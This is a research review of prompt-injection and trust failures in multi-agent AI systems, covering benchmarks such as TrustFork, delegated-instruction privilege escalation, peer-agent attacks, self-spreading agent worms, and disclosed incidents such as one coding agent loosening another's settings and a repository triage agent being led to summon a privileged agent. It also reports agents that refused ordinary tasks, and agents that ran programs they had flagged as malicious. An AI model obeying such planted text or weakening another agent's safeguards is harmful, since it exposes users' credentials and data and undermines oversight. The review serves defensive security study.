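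The security company Trail of Bits (2025), in *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, reproduced the attack in a fourth framework, Google's Agent Development Kit. Its demonstrations show that the attack works there, but it published no success rates. In one, a web-reading agent saved a planted "preference" to its memory, and a later visit to a different page triggered the code-running agent. In another, the attack bypassed a safety check on web page text because it was placed in the web address instead.

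### Warnings that the orchestrator never received

In several of Triedman and colleagues' CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that a program was malicious and wrote warnings next to the code, but reported success without mentioning the danger. The orchestrator then told it to run the program, and it did.

In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the harmful program, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own version. It included a comment that nobody should execute the program, but the code-running agent executed it anyway. In another CrewAI run, the orchestrator suspected that running the file was unsafe. It first tried a "safe" procedure on a harmless dummy file, noticed that this wasn't the file the user wanted, and then ran the original.

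The researchers present these as individual cases and don't report how often they occur. The cases suggest why a group of agents may not be careful even when one of its subagents is. An orchestrator built to work around failures can mistake a refusal for another failure, and a warning has no effect if it stays in a code comment that the orchestrator doesn't read.

### Retests with newer models

The 45% to 64% rates come from models that developers have since replaced. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) ran a similar attack in CrewAI with four newer models, giving a single agent and a group of agents the same tools. The user asked for a purchase and told the agents to look online for a fix if anything went wrong. The checkout page then returned an error, and a forum post offered a false fix that sent an attacker the user's session tokens, which let whoever holds them act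 as the logged-in user.

Each rate in the table comes from 36 runs, a third of them with extra safety instructions and a third with a planning step before the task.

| Model | Single agent | Group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 47% |

The gap is largest for the model that resisted best alone. Malla and Siby attribute the weakness of groups partly to context lost at each hand-off. One agent downloaded the tokens, saved them to a file and returned control. When the same agent later received a request from another agent to upload the file, its context no longer showed that the contents were sensitive, whereas a single agent would have had both steps in its context.

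GPT-5.2's result was the opposite, but not because its agents were better at noticing the attack. The researchers examined 26 group runs in which the attack failed, across the two GPT models. In 22 of them, an agent had wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool it needed, a mistake that would also have ruined an honest task.

Warnings also came too late to help. Sonnet 4.6 alerted the user in 94% of its runs, but groups of Sonnet 4.6 agents leaked the tokens in 58% of their runs, so most of those warnings about leaks must have come after the attack had worked. GPT-5.2 never warned the user. The extra safety instructions cut the leak rate to zero for three of the four single agents but for only one of the four groups.

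These rates are hard to generalise because the user had asked the agents to find and apply fixes from strangers. An agent without that instruction would have less reason to trust the forum post.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that attacks succeeded much less often against some recent models. They rebuilt an established benchmark of planted instructions so that an orchestrator had to delegate to two to four specialised subagents, and ran 949 attack cases per model. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of cases with GPT-4.1, 24.6% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5.

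The low figures may overstate how well these models resist hijacking. Fable 5 refused 52 of the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks, and an agent is hard to hijack if it refuses to work. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of only 2.1%, but it completed barely a quarter of the ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as evidence of general robustness, since the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. Most of the attacks also give instructions outright, so the test doesn't show how these models handle a plausible false error.

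Attackers who can adapt do better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contest didn't test orchestrators, but it suggests that planted instructions work less reliably against newer models but can still do harm. Attackers who can easily retry may accept a success rate of 0.5%.

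### Choosing an agent by its description

An orchestrator can also go wrong before it receives any report, when it chooses which agent to ask. Under the A2A protocol, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file containing its name, a description of its skills and its address. The orchestrator's model uses this text to decide whether to send the agent work. The agent's owner writes the card and has a reason to present the agent favorably.

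*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) lists ten ways to abuse an A2A agent card. Some are crude, such as hiding instructions in the description. Others need no instructions. An owner can claim accuracy that was never measured, or advertise a skill the agent doesn't have, and win work that should have gone to another agent. A2A lets owners sign their cards, but a signature shows only who published the card and that nobody has altered it, so a dishonest owner can still sign a false description.

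Public cards are still rare; the researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310. They also built a checker that reads a card before the orchestrator does. On real cards that they had modified, the best version caught 97.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a set of invented cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on which of nine language models was used. These tests measure whether a checker can spot a bad card, not how often a bad card changes an orchestrator's choice.

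### TrustFork: one risky subagent among four

TrustFork, a benchmark from September 2026, tracks both that choice and its result. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave an orchestrator four subagents, labelled A to D. One had a private goal that made its advice risky, while the other three worked for the user. The orchestrator saw a short description of each subagent but not the private goal. It could not access the files directly, so it had to make every change through a subagent.

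The tasks come from 30 scenarios in which something in the workspace is dangerous, such as a cache-cleaning add-on that deletes too much, a web page with a planted instruction or a corrupted memory file. Each scenario has 63 versions, from every combination of these settings:

- **Displayed identity (seven options):** no identity; the true or swapped model name; the true or reversed tier, meaning a top model or a cheaper one; or the true or reversed family, meaning whether the subagent comes from the same model family as the orchestrator.
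- **Risky goal (three options):** ignore the danger, pursue the attack, or seek more control over the work.
- **Consultation (three options):** at least one subagent, exactly two, or all four.

This gives 30 × 63 = 1,890 tasks. Mao and colleagues ran them on 16 systems, with eight orchestrator models in the OpenCode harness, four in OpenClaw and four in Pi. Of the 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 were valid, meaning that the orchestrator had consulted the required number of subagents.

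Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged the runs. Human experts scored a sample of 96 runs without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with them in 92.7% of cases on whether the risky subagent had kept control despite contrary evidence. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.72. That is good enough to identify large differences between systems, but small ones could be due to the judge's errors.

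### How often contradicted advice kept control

Mao and colleagues use "operational authority" for control over who does the work, who checks it, whose advice takes priority and who makes the changes. The risky subagent captures this authority if another subagent contradicts its response and the orchestrator still adopts the response or acts on it. Across the 16 systems, this happened in an average of 72.0% of the runs with such a contradiction. The table gives each system's capture rate and terminal harm, a score from 0 to 100 for how unsafe the workspace was at the end.

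| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 48.6% / 20.5 | – | 55.4% / 17.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 75.1% / 27.6 | – | 53.1% / 23.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 92.0% / 12.6 | – | – |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% / 13.6 | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% / 17.9 | 66.7% / 13.4 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% / 34.3 | 57.7% / 36.5 | – |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% / 17.6 | 48.0% / 16.7 | 65.3% / 20.6 |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% / 31.3 | 90.9% / 42.0 | 83.1% / 33.2 |

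The 72.0% capture rate gives each system equal weight, regardless of how many contradicted runs it had. Mao and colleagues don't report the number of contradicted runs per system, so Kimi-K2.6's 100.0% could rest on a small sample. They list 760 runs in which authority persisted after a contradiction. If these are the runs behind the capture rate, the rate covers only about a thousand of the 27,826 runs. It is not the share of all tasks in which orchestrators followed bad advice.

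Another result covers only the eight OpenCode systems. When the orchestrator had consulted all four subagents and at least one had recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but determined the outcome in 25.0%. If both percentages refer to the same set of tasks, the safer response determined the outcome in about 30% of the tasks where it was available.

Among OpenCode tasks with at least one unsafe response, consulting all four subagents instead of choosing freely among them cut the adoption of unsafe claims from 63.8% to 33.5%. However, the share of tasks in which the danger spread into the rest of the work fell by only five percentage points. The extra subagents provided more evidence against the risky response, but also more that seemed to support it.

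TrustFork's design probably makes orchestrators look more dependent on their subagents than many real ones are. Its orchestrators could only delegate the checking of a disputed file, whereas an orchestrator in Claude Code, for example, can open the file itself.

### What changed when the label changed

In OpenCode, an orchestrator obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and 74.6% with reversed ones. The risky response governed execution, the stage when files were changed, in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones, so the labels influenced whom the orchestrator heard from much more than what it finally did.

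Other labels had similar effects. Swapping two model names raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator adopted the risky advice from 56.2% to 70.8%. Reversing the tier labels raised the share in which it consulted the risky subagent first from 12.3% to 33.9%. In groups with several model families, orchestrators also gave the subagent that truly belonged to their own family about 20 percentage points more of the work than an even split would.

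These comparisons may not fully isolate the label's effect. TrustFork can change a label without changing the model behind it, but each of the 63 versions also has a fixed set of models for its four subagents. In Mao and colleagues' paired examples, that set changes along with the label, so some of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% could come from the models.

The objecting subagent's family also mattered. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when one subagent from its own family contradicted that response, compared with 3.3% when the objection came from another family. However, in the same-family cases the orchestrator had more often consulted the risky subagent first, so it already had a stronger preference for the risky response when it received the objection.

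### Why captured authority is not the same as harm

Kimi-K3 and Kimi-K2.6 had the highest capture rates of all 16 systems, yet they also had the lowest terminal harm in OpenCode. This is partly because the two measures cover different runs. Capture counts only runs in which a subagent contradicted the risky response, while terminal harm averages over every valid run. A system that rarely meets a contradiction can therefore have a high capture rate and still finish most of its work safely. If no subagent objects to a destructive command, the run adds to the harm score but can't count as capture.

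Capture also includes cases where the orchestrator adopted advice but took no dangerous action. In one Kimi-K3 run, the user wanted a copy of an outside code repository. Subagent C found that the add-on for the job would download a program and alter startup files, but recommended going ahead. The orchestrator treated C's response as the main one, then declined to copy anything and asked the user for an address it could verify. The judge gave the run a harm score of zero.

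Mao and colleagues describe capture as most frequent in the systems with the least harm, which fits the two Kimi systems but not the whole table. Minimax-M2.5 in OpenClaw had a capture rate of 90.9% and the highest harm score, 42.0. Across the 16 systems, the correlation between capture rate and harm score is only about 0.14. A high capture rate therefore doesn't reliably predict damage to users, and a low harm score is only weak evidence that an orchestrator weighs its reports well.

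### Corrections that arrived late or not at all

Contrary evidence was much more useful when the orchestrator acted on it early. Among OpenCode tasks in which all four subagents responded and contrary evidence arrived, the danger spread in 13.4% of cases when the orchestrator corrected course before the first action and in 56.5% when it did so afterward. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

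The harness determined how much of the evidence reached the orchestrator. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks in OpenCode, 51.3% in Pi and 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had launched every subagent the orchestrator requested. The rates of independent checks before action were 46.8%, 37.0% and 19.0%, respectively.

The cause can be as ordinary as a rate limit, a cap on how many requests a provider will accept. In one OpenClaw run, the orchestrator, GLM-4.7, asked subagent A to inspect an add-on and subagent B to install it. A began its inspection, but the session hit a rate limit and the result never reached the orchestrator. Meanwhile, B installed the add-on, which was malicious. The orchestrator then confirmed that the new files existed, which showed that the installation had worked but not that it was safe.

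In an OpenCode run, the orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Luna, had one subagent edit a poisoned add-on and another review it without permission to change anything. The reviewer correctly reported that the dangerous text was still active. The orchestrator sent the review back to the first subagent, which left the text in place and declared the job finished. The first subagent therefore controlled the outcome even though the reviewer had better evidence.

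### Three defences against misleading identities

Mao and colleagues tested three defences, all with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator. The first hid every model name, tier and family from the orchestrator, including any that appeared in the subagents' replies. The second, attestation, confirmed to the orchestrator which provider and model each subagent really used. The third blocked a subagent from changing anything until it had completed a read-only check, and required a new check after each change.

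The table gives two of the eight scores for each harness. "Missed risk" measures how far the system failed to recognise the danger. Higher numbers are worse for both scores.

| Harness | Score | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Missed risk | 24.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| OpenCode | Terminal harm | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
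| OpenClaw | Missed risk | 25.7 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 32.0 |
| OpenClaw | Terminal harm | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | Missed risk | 23.1 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 15.2 |
| Pi | Terminal harm | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Hiding identities was the most consistent defence and improved 20 of the 24 scores across the three harnesses. But terminal harm got worse in OpenCode and Pi, accounting for two of the four scores that worsened. Across the nine combinations of defence and harness, terminal harm fell in only two, and one of those declines was 0.3 points. Mao and colleagues don't report capture rates for these trials, so it is unknown whether any of the defences would have lowered the 72.0% capture rate.

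Attestation increased terminal harm in every harness, though by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the orchestrator finding a confirmed label more persuasive. The attestation correctly identified the risky subagent's model but didn't reveal its private goal, which was the problem. A signed Agent Card wouldn't reveal such a goal either.

The check before action improved six of eight scores in OpenCode and Pi but worsened six in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues link this to how little evidence OpenClaw returns. The defence also has a design weakness, because the subagent making the change can perform the required check itself. It can satisfy the rule by reading a harmless file and then proceed. In OpenCode, the extra checking raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

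## Experiments on delegated instructions and trust between peers

Subagents can mislead an orchestrator with false reports, and an orchestrator can also mislead its subagents. In experiments since July 2025, agents have repeatedly carried out harmful instructions that reached them through another agent. The experiments show less clearly why the agents complied.

### How delegated text loses its origin

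When an orchestrator copies text from a file into a subagent's task message, the text moves from the tool role to the user role, as the refund example showed. Nothing in the subagent's context records that the text came from a file.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, call this instruction privilege escalation. They rank the places where text can appear in a model's context as

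tool < user < system-effective,

where "system-effective" covers system prompts and anything else that ranks above the user's messages. Escalation occurs when a harness builds a new context and puts text at a higher level than the one at which it first arrived. Text can even reach the top level if it ends up in a custom subagent's definition, because the harness loads that definition as a system prompt.

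In an escalation, a model can read the label correctly and still go wrong because the label no longer matches the text's origin. In the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured, the model instead misjudges who wrote a passage because of its style.

Delegation can also hide who the user is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a subagent that calls a tool with a credential identifying the running program but not the user. Neither the instruction nor the credential then shows who made the request.

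More levels of authority might preserve the difference. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five levels, based on message roles, while agents read from many more kinds of source. The patcher would need three levels instead of one to distinguish the developer's words, the orchestrator's own reasoning and text copied from a file. It is unclear whether current models could handle many more levels reliably.

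### Tests in six coding harnesses

In August 2026, He and colleagues tested six coding harnesses, each paired with one model. They set 13 objectives for the attacker, including stealing credentials, deleting a database and gaining remote control of the computer. The user wanted to set up an ordinary to-do application, and all the attacker's text was in repository files that the agents read through tools. The malicious code was plain, readable Python, so the models had a fair chance to recognise it.

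The baseline used three published injection techniques that left the harmful instruction at the tool level. In the main test, a subagent received the harmful task as a user message. The table gives results for sessions where agents could act without approval.

| Harness | Model | Objectives reached at tool level | Objectives reached through delegation | Success per attempt through delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
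| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Qwen Code | Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% |
| Kimi | Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% |

Automatic permission review, in which a second model checks proposed actions, did not prevent the attacks in any of the three harnesses that offered it.

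A score of 13 means every objective succeeded at least once within ten attempts, so the last column is the better measure of reliability. Claude Code's rate was lower only because its main agent often didn't hand over the harmful task. Every subagent that received the task carried it out.

The comparison changes more than the message role, because the delegated task was worded differently from the baseline attacks and the subagent started without the main agent's context. One illustrative case comes closer to a controlled comparison. GPT-5.5 in Codex inspected a server program, recognised that it would accept commands from outside, and refused to start it. A subagent running the same model started the program when it received the request as a delegated task, but it hadn't inspected the program first, so the role may not explain the whole difference.

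These results are also specific to the versions tested. The experiment by He and colleagues used Claude Code 2.1.210, so it doesn't show how well newer versions follow the rule that a delegated message can't count as the developer's approval.

### Requests from a peer agent

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested three attacks meant to make 18 models run a malicious program. In direct injection, the attacker typed a harmful prompt to an agent that had a command shell. In the poisoned-document test, an innocent user asked a question and the agent retrieved a document with hidden instructions. In the peer test, one agent retrieved the document and asked a second agent, which had the shell, to run the command. The researchers built all the agents with LangChain and LangGraph.

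They wrote six versions of the harmful prompt and ran each up to three times. They classed a model as vulnerable if any of its runs succeeded. The rates in the table's second column come from the latest version of the paper. That version also reports results for each prompt, which allow a stricter count across all 108 model-prompt pairs.

| Attack | Vulnerable models | Successful pairings of model and prompt |
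|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 80 of 108 (74%) |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 63 of 108 (58%) |
| Request from a peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 88 of 108 (81%) |

The 100% therefore means that every model complied at least once, though the attack still failed in nearly a fifth of the pairings. Compared with direct injection, six models complied with more of the prompts when the request came from a peer, seven complied with the same number and five complied with fewer. The largest increases were in models that had best resisted direct injection: Llama 4 went from none of the six prompts to four, Claude Sonnet 4 from one to four, and Claude Opus 4 from two to five. Attackers could get around some refusals by using a second agent, but the models weren't generally more likely to comply with agents than with people.

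Lupinacci and colleagues say that their design isolates trust between agents as the only relevant factor, but the message changed along with the sender. The direct prompts surrounded the command with text that pressed the agent to comply, which may have made the command look suspicious. The second agent received the command alone. Its system prompt also said that other agents would call on it to complete operations, so obeying them was its job. A fair comparison would have a person send the same bare command to the same agent, but the paper reports no such test.

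A follow-up with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the command shell with a tool for testing network connections. Direct injection and poisoned documents still worked, but the peer request failed with all three models. The second agent took the network address it needed from the message and did not act on the rest. When the researchers supplied a tool that could also start other programs, the peer request again worked with all three models. The success of the peer request therefore depended on the second agent's tools as well as on who made the request.

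Once agents act on one another's messages, an instruction can also tell each recipient to pass it on. Morris II demonstrated such self-spreading instructions in email assistants, and Prompt Infection did so among agents that exchange messages. *AgentWorm* (2026) reported that they spread across several hops in a production-scale group of long-running agents, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reported that they spread between different frameworks through files that agents keep.

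### Disclosure at different levels of trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) studied what agents reveal to one another. In each of 19 invented scenarios, a "seeker" agent asks for help from a "custodian" agent that holds sensitive data. For example, a project manager's agent might need the team's total payroll cost for a budget. Names and individual salaries would go beyond the minimum necessary information.

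The researchers set the custodian's trust in the seeker, τ, to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 interaction chains across four models and three frameworks. Each chain is a separate conversation between two agents, not a delegation chain with several levels.

The over-exposure rate (OER) is the share of conversations in which the custodian's final output exceeds the minimum:

OER(τ) = conversations with excess disclosure ÷ all conversations at trust level τ.

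If the custodian reveals too much in 12 of 100 conversations, the rate is 0.12. In the strictest version of the measure, revealing any sensitive item counts as excess, so the rate is an upper limit.

Authorization drift (AD) is the variance of that rate across the three trust levels:

AD = ⅓ × Σ (OER(τ) − m)²,

where m is the average of the three rates. The table shows the results for the framework AgentScope.

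| Model | OER at τ = 0.1 | OER at τ = 0.5 | OER at τ = 0.9 | Authorization drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.0243 |
| DeepSeek | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.0268 |
| Qwen | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.0310 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.0783 |

Despite its name, authorization drift doesn't measure a change in anyone's permissions. It also doesn't show whether the over-exposure rate rose or fell, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.12 would score the same as a rise from 0.12 to 0.50. The score can be low even when disclosure is high. With DeepSeek in AutoGen, drift was only 0.0068, but the over-exposure rate was already 0.379 at the lowest trust level.

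Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. DeepSeek's rates in LangGraph were 0.261, 0.462 and 0.468, which give a drift of about 0.009, but Xu and colleagues report 0.0296 and rank LangGraph as the most sensitive framework. They also say that task success rises with trust, but the success figures they quote for Llama-3-8B are the same as its over-exposure rates, so those figures are weak evidence of a separate benefit.

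The main difficulty is that the trust setting adjusts how readily the custodian refuses or checks a request, and how much detail it gives. An agent that refuses less and says more will reveal more, whether or not it trusts the other agent. The experiment therefore measures how much more a custodian reveals when its rules are relaxed for the sake of cooperation. It doesn't test whether the custodian would run a harmful command, because the researchers disabled all tools.

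### Do agents comply because the sender is an agent?

Testing this explanation requires changing only the other party's stated identity. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *The Interlocutor Effect*, did this with requests for personal data, using four older models and 222 scenarios. When the models answered in plain text, they leaked data in 83.3% of cases if the prompt described the recipient as a human user and 94.8% if it described the recipient as an AI agent. When they answered in a structured data format, the rates were 82.6% and 83.1%. These rates are high because the scenarios were adversarial; in ordinary ones, leakage was 12%.

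In a further control, El Yagoubi and colleagues described the recipient as a human software engineer in a similar technical workflow. GPT-4o leaked an average of 4.2 items to the ordinary user, 4.8 to the engineer and 5.0 to the agent. The last two figures are statistically indistinguishable, so a technical setting may account for most of the effect. They found no significant effect when they ran this control on Llama 3.3 70B.

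Recent models also give little weight to another agent's unsupported claims. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested whether 18 models would abandon a correct answer when a peer simply asserted a different one. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 never did, while Llama-3.1-8B did in 51% of cases.

Identity can still matter in other ways. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) has seven peers give the same wrong answer and varies whether the model belongs to their group, for example as an AI among AIs or among humans. It compares each result with a version that mentions no groups, and describes the models' conformity as dependent on identity. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) found that agents with lower status were more likely to comply with unsafe requests. A subagent has lower status than its orchestrator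 by design, so rank could matter even if being an AI doesn't.

### Do they comply because of the message role?

*Position, Role or Label?* (2026) keeps the text of conflicting instructions fixed and changes only how they reach the model, across 1,080 scenarios. In two families of Qwen models, the system role did not protect an instruction that came first in the conversation, so position matters as well as role. Delegation changes both, because a subagent receives the copied text in a new role and a new, much shorter conversation.

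He et al. provide evidence for the role explanation without involving a second agent. Some harnesses let an agent store a goal or schedule a task, and later return the stored text to the agent as a user message. The researchers tested four of these features in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, and all 13 objectives succeeded through each one. Trust in peers can't explain that result, although the change in context might contribute to it.

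A message's role seems to affect factual claims differently from instructions. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in two ways. Models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) when it arrived as a subagent's tool result, and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Models adopted the report more often from tool output even though tool output is supposed to have the least authority over what an agent does. A likely reason is that models treat tools as sources of facts and users as sources of tasks. In the same experiments, explicit instructions planted in files failed in every setting tested, while forged records often succeeded.

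A decisive experiment would give identical subagents the same task in the same context and vary only the message role and the stated sender. *Position, Role or Label?* comes closest to this design, but it studies conflicts between instructions, whereas a subagent often has only one instruction to follow.

### Did the agent have a reason to refuse?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) observes that developers generally don't train models to question the user's authority. A subagent that carries out a plausible task given in the user role is therefore doing what its training rewards. It may also see too little of the job to notice anything wrong. If an orchestrator tells the runner only to execute a certain script, the runner can't know that the script has nothing to do with refunds.

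*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. The agent always refused harmful tasks when working alone, but almost never refused when an orchestrator gave it the work in small steps. The paper concludes that the steps hid the intent that would have alerted the agent. However, the agent also refused harmless tasks when working alone, so the comparison may partly show an overcautious agent becoming more cooperative.

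Wang and Mannby tested more directly how agents respond when they have grounds for doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no access to the source in 180 cases, and it gave up a correct answer in 112 of them when a supposed expert contradicted it and cited evidence. It never gave up a correct answer when it could see the source. In a separate test with a real harness, a warning that the files might be unreliable cut successful deceptions from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40.

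Attacks also succeeded more often when the subagent was weaker than the orchestrator. In Claude Code, a forged archivist's note misled the system in 20 of 180 cases when Claude Opus 5 delegated the reading to the weaker Haiku 4.5, and in none when the subagent was also Opus 5. In Codex, the figures were 44 with a weaker subagent and 1 with an equal one. The orchestrator therefore became more credulous when the agent reading the evidence was less likely to report what was suspicious about it, not simply because the reading was delegated.

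Together, the controls most strongly support missing evidence and missing context as causes of misplaced trust. The message role probably adds to the problem when the text is an instruction. The controls give the least support to a general tendency to trust other agents because they are agents, at least in recent models.

### How far scripted tests resemble real work

Scripted tests arrange for the harmful text to reach its target. Lupinacci and colleagues placed the whole malicious prompt in one passage so the agent would be likely to retrieve it, while He and colleagues gave the attacker control of the repository files. Wang and Mannby left both commercial harnesses unmodified but made the orchestrators delegate. The rates measure what happens after an attacker has reached that point, so a developer can't read them as the chance of an attack during ordinary work.

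Programming may also give agents better ways to check a claim. Wang and Mannby's forged-record attack did not carry over to a code repository, where an agent could verify a statement with one quick search. This is encouraging for factual claims about code but less so for instructions, since He and colleagues ran all their tests on a coding task.

Less scripted experiments suggest that the problem extends to requests from people. In open-ended conversations in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners. One agent returned records of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the person asking. The agents refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. These case studies don't give a general rate of compliance, but the agents behaved similarly to subagents that carry out any task that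 looks routine.

Most tests also end within one session, but a coding agent may keep notes and return to a project for months. Chu found no benchmark that measures attacks that build up across sessions. If the record of an instruction's source was lost and a subagent read the instruction in a saved note days later, none of the benchmarks would test for it.

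## Reports from deployed systems: disclosed flaws and incidents

Systems in daily use have real accounts, shared files and human reviewers, which can stop an attack or make it worse. The five cases in the table involve products, protocols or code repositories already in use, and each depended on what one agent could pass to another. Only one case, caused by OpenAI's own agents, did confirmed damage, and the other four are demonstrations by researchers.

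| Date | System | What the design relied on | Result | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | GitHub Copilot and Claude Code in one project | Only the developer changes an agent's settings | One agent could loosen the other's restrictions | Demonstration |
| October 2025 | Agents connected by A2A | A remote agent keeps to the task | Private data disclosed and shares bought without permission | Demonstration with purpose-built agents |
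| November 2025 | ServiceNow's Now Assist | Agents on one team can safely recruit one another | A low-ranking user could read a restricted record | Demonstration |
| June 2026 | The code repository of Google's ADK | A trusted account's comments express a trusted person's wishes | A stranger's text could start a privileged agent | Demonstration, partly in a replica |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's test environment | Agents in separate sandboxes can't communicate | Break-in at Hugging Face | Accident |

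### Two coding agents in one project folder

Some developers run two coding agents on the same code, for example to have one review the other's work. Security researcher Johann Rehberger showed in *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Embrace The Red) that a misled agent can remove another agent's restrictions. Text planted by an attacker leads GitHub Copilot to edit the files that hold Claude Code's settings or standing instructions. The next time the developer opens Claude Code, it loads the altered files and can then run the attacker's code. Claude Code could change Copilot's settings in the same way.

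The agents affect each other only through files that both may edit, with no orchestrator and no messages between them. This is the same ambient authority that let Sumner's agents overwrite one another's work in the Bun port. After Rehberger's earlier reports, some vendors had stopped agents from changing their own settings without the user's permission. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that running a second agent undoes that protection.

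Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Microsoft decided that the issue wasn't severe enough to need an immediate fix, though the company might improve its protections later. Six months later, Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code and Codex each declined to weaken its own security settings but would weaken the other's. Administrators can prevent this by locking both products' settings, but they have to lock each product's separately, and neither product locks them by default.

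### A public agent that could start a privileged one

The case closest to the refund example comes from the public repository for the Python version of Google's Agent Development Kit, where Google used AI agents for routine chores. One agent sorted incoming pull requests, which are proposed changes that anyone can submit. A more powerful agent reviewed code and carried out other instructions, but only when a maintainer or another trusted person called it in a comment.

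*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), a Pillar Security report, describes how a stranger could get past that restriction. The sorting agent posted its comments through an ordinary user account with collaborator status, so if it wrote a comment that called the powerful agent, the comment would pass the check on the author's status. A stranger only had to submit a pull request whose text led the sorting agent to write that comment.

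The check correctly identified the account but, as with an orchestrator's task message, couldn't show where the words had come from. But in Google's repository, the two agents were connected because one could write comments and the other acted on them. No program had been set up to delegate from one to the other.

Lisichkin tested the hand-off in a replica of the setup, so the full attack never ran in Google's repository. Another researcher had already made the real sorting agent print a harmless marker, which was evidence that the attack's first step would work there. In the replica, the agent ignored the planted request until Lisichkin made it look like part of the sorting job.

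The powerful agent's access token let it edit comments, dismiss reviews and approve changes, but not merge code. An attacker could have forged a record in which a maintainer asked for a review and the agent approved the code, but a person would still have had to accept the change. Google therefore declined to pay a reward for the report, which Lisichkin had submitted on June 2, 2026, but by July 9 it had strengthened the repository's protections.

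Soon after Lisichkin's discovery, Google added two agents with the same weakness. The first analyzed issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone can post, and its comments could start the second, which wrote code to fix the issues. The second agent ran with more valuable credentials, including a long-lived token for the collaborator account and a key for a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin also found ways around the filter on its commands and made a video in which text in an issue led to the theft of the token.

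Lisichkin reported this on June 5. Google had removed the affected automation by July 2 and confirmed the fix on July 21. It rated the impact as reduced because code from the repository went through a further internal review before reaching Google's codebase. Lisichkin couldn't tell from public information whether the stolen token would have allowed direct changes to the main code.

The attack was a demonstration on production agents. Pillar Security calls it the first practical case of using one agent to attack another in a production system. Lisichkin also gave Google a log of other people's attempts to plant instructions in the repository, but doesn't report that any reached a privileged agent. The flaws were in the repository's automation, not in the ADK library, so they are weak evidence about applications that developers build with ADK.

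### Agents that recruit one another by default

Now Assist is a set of AI agents in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to handle IT requests and other internal work. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (November 2025) reported on an attack that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated against it. Now Assist has an orchestrator, though it isn't a programming tool.

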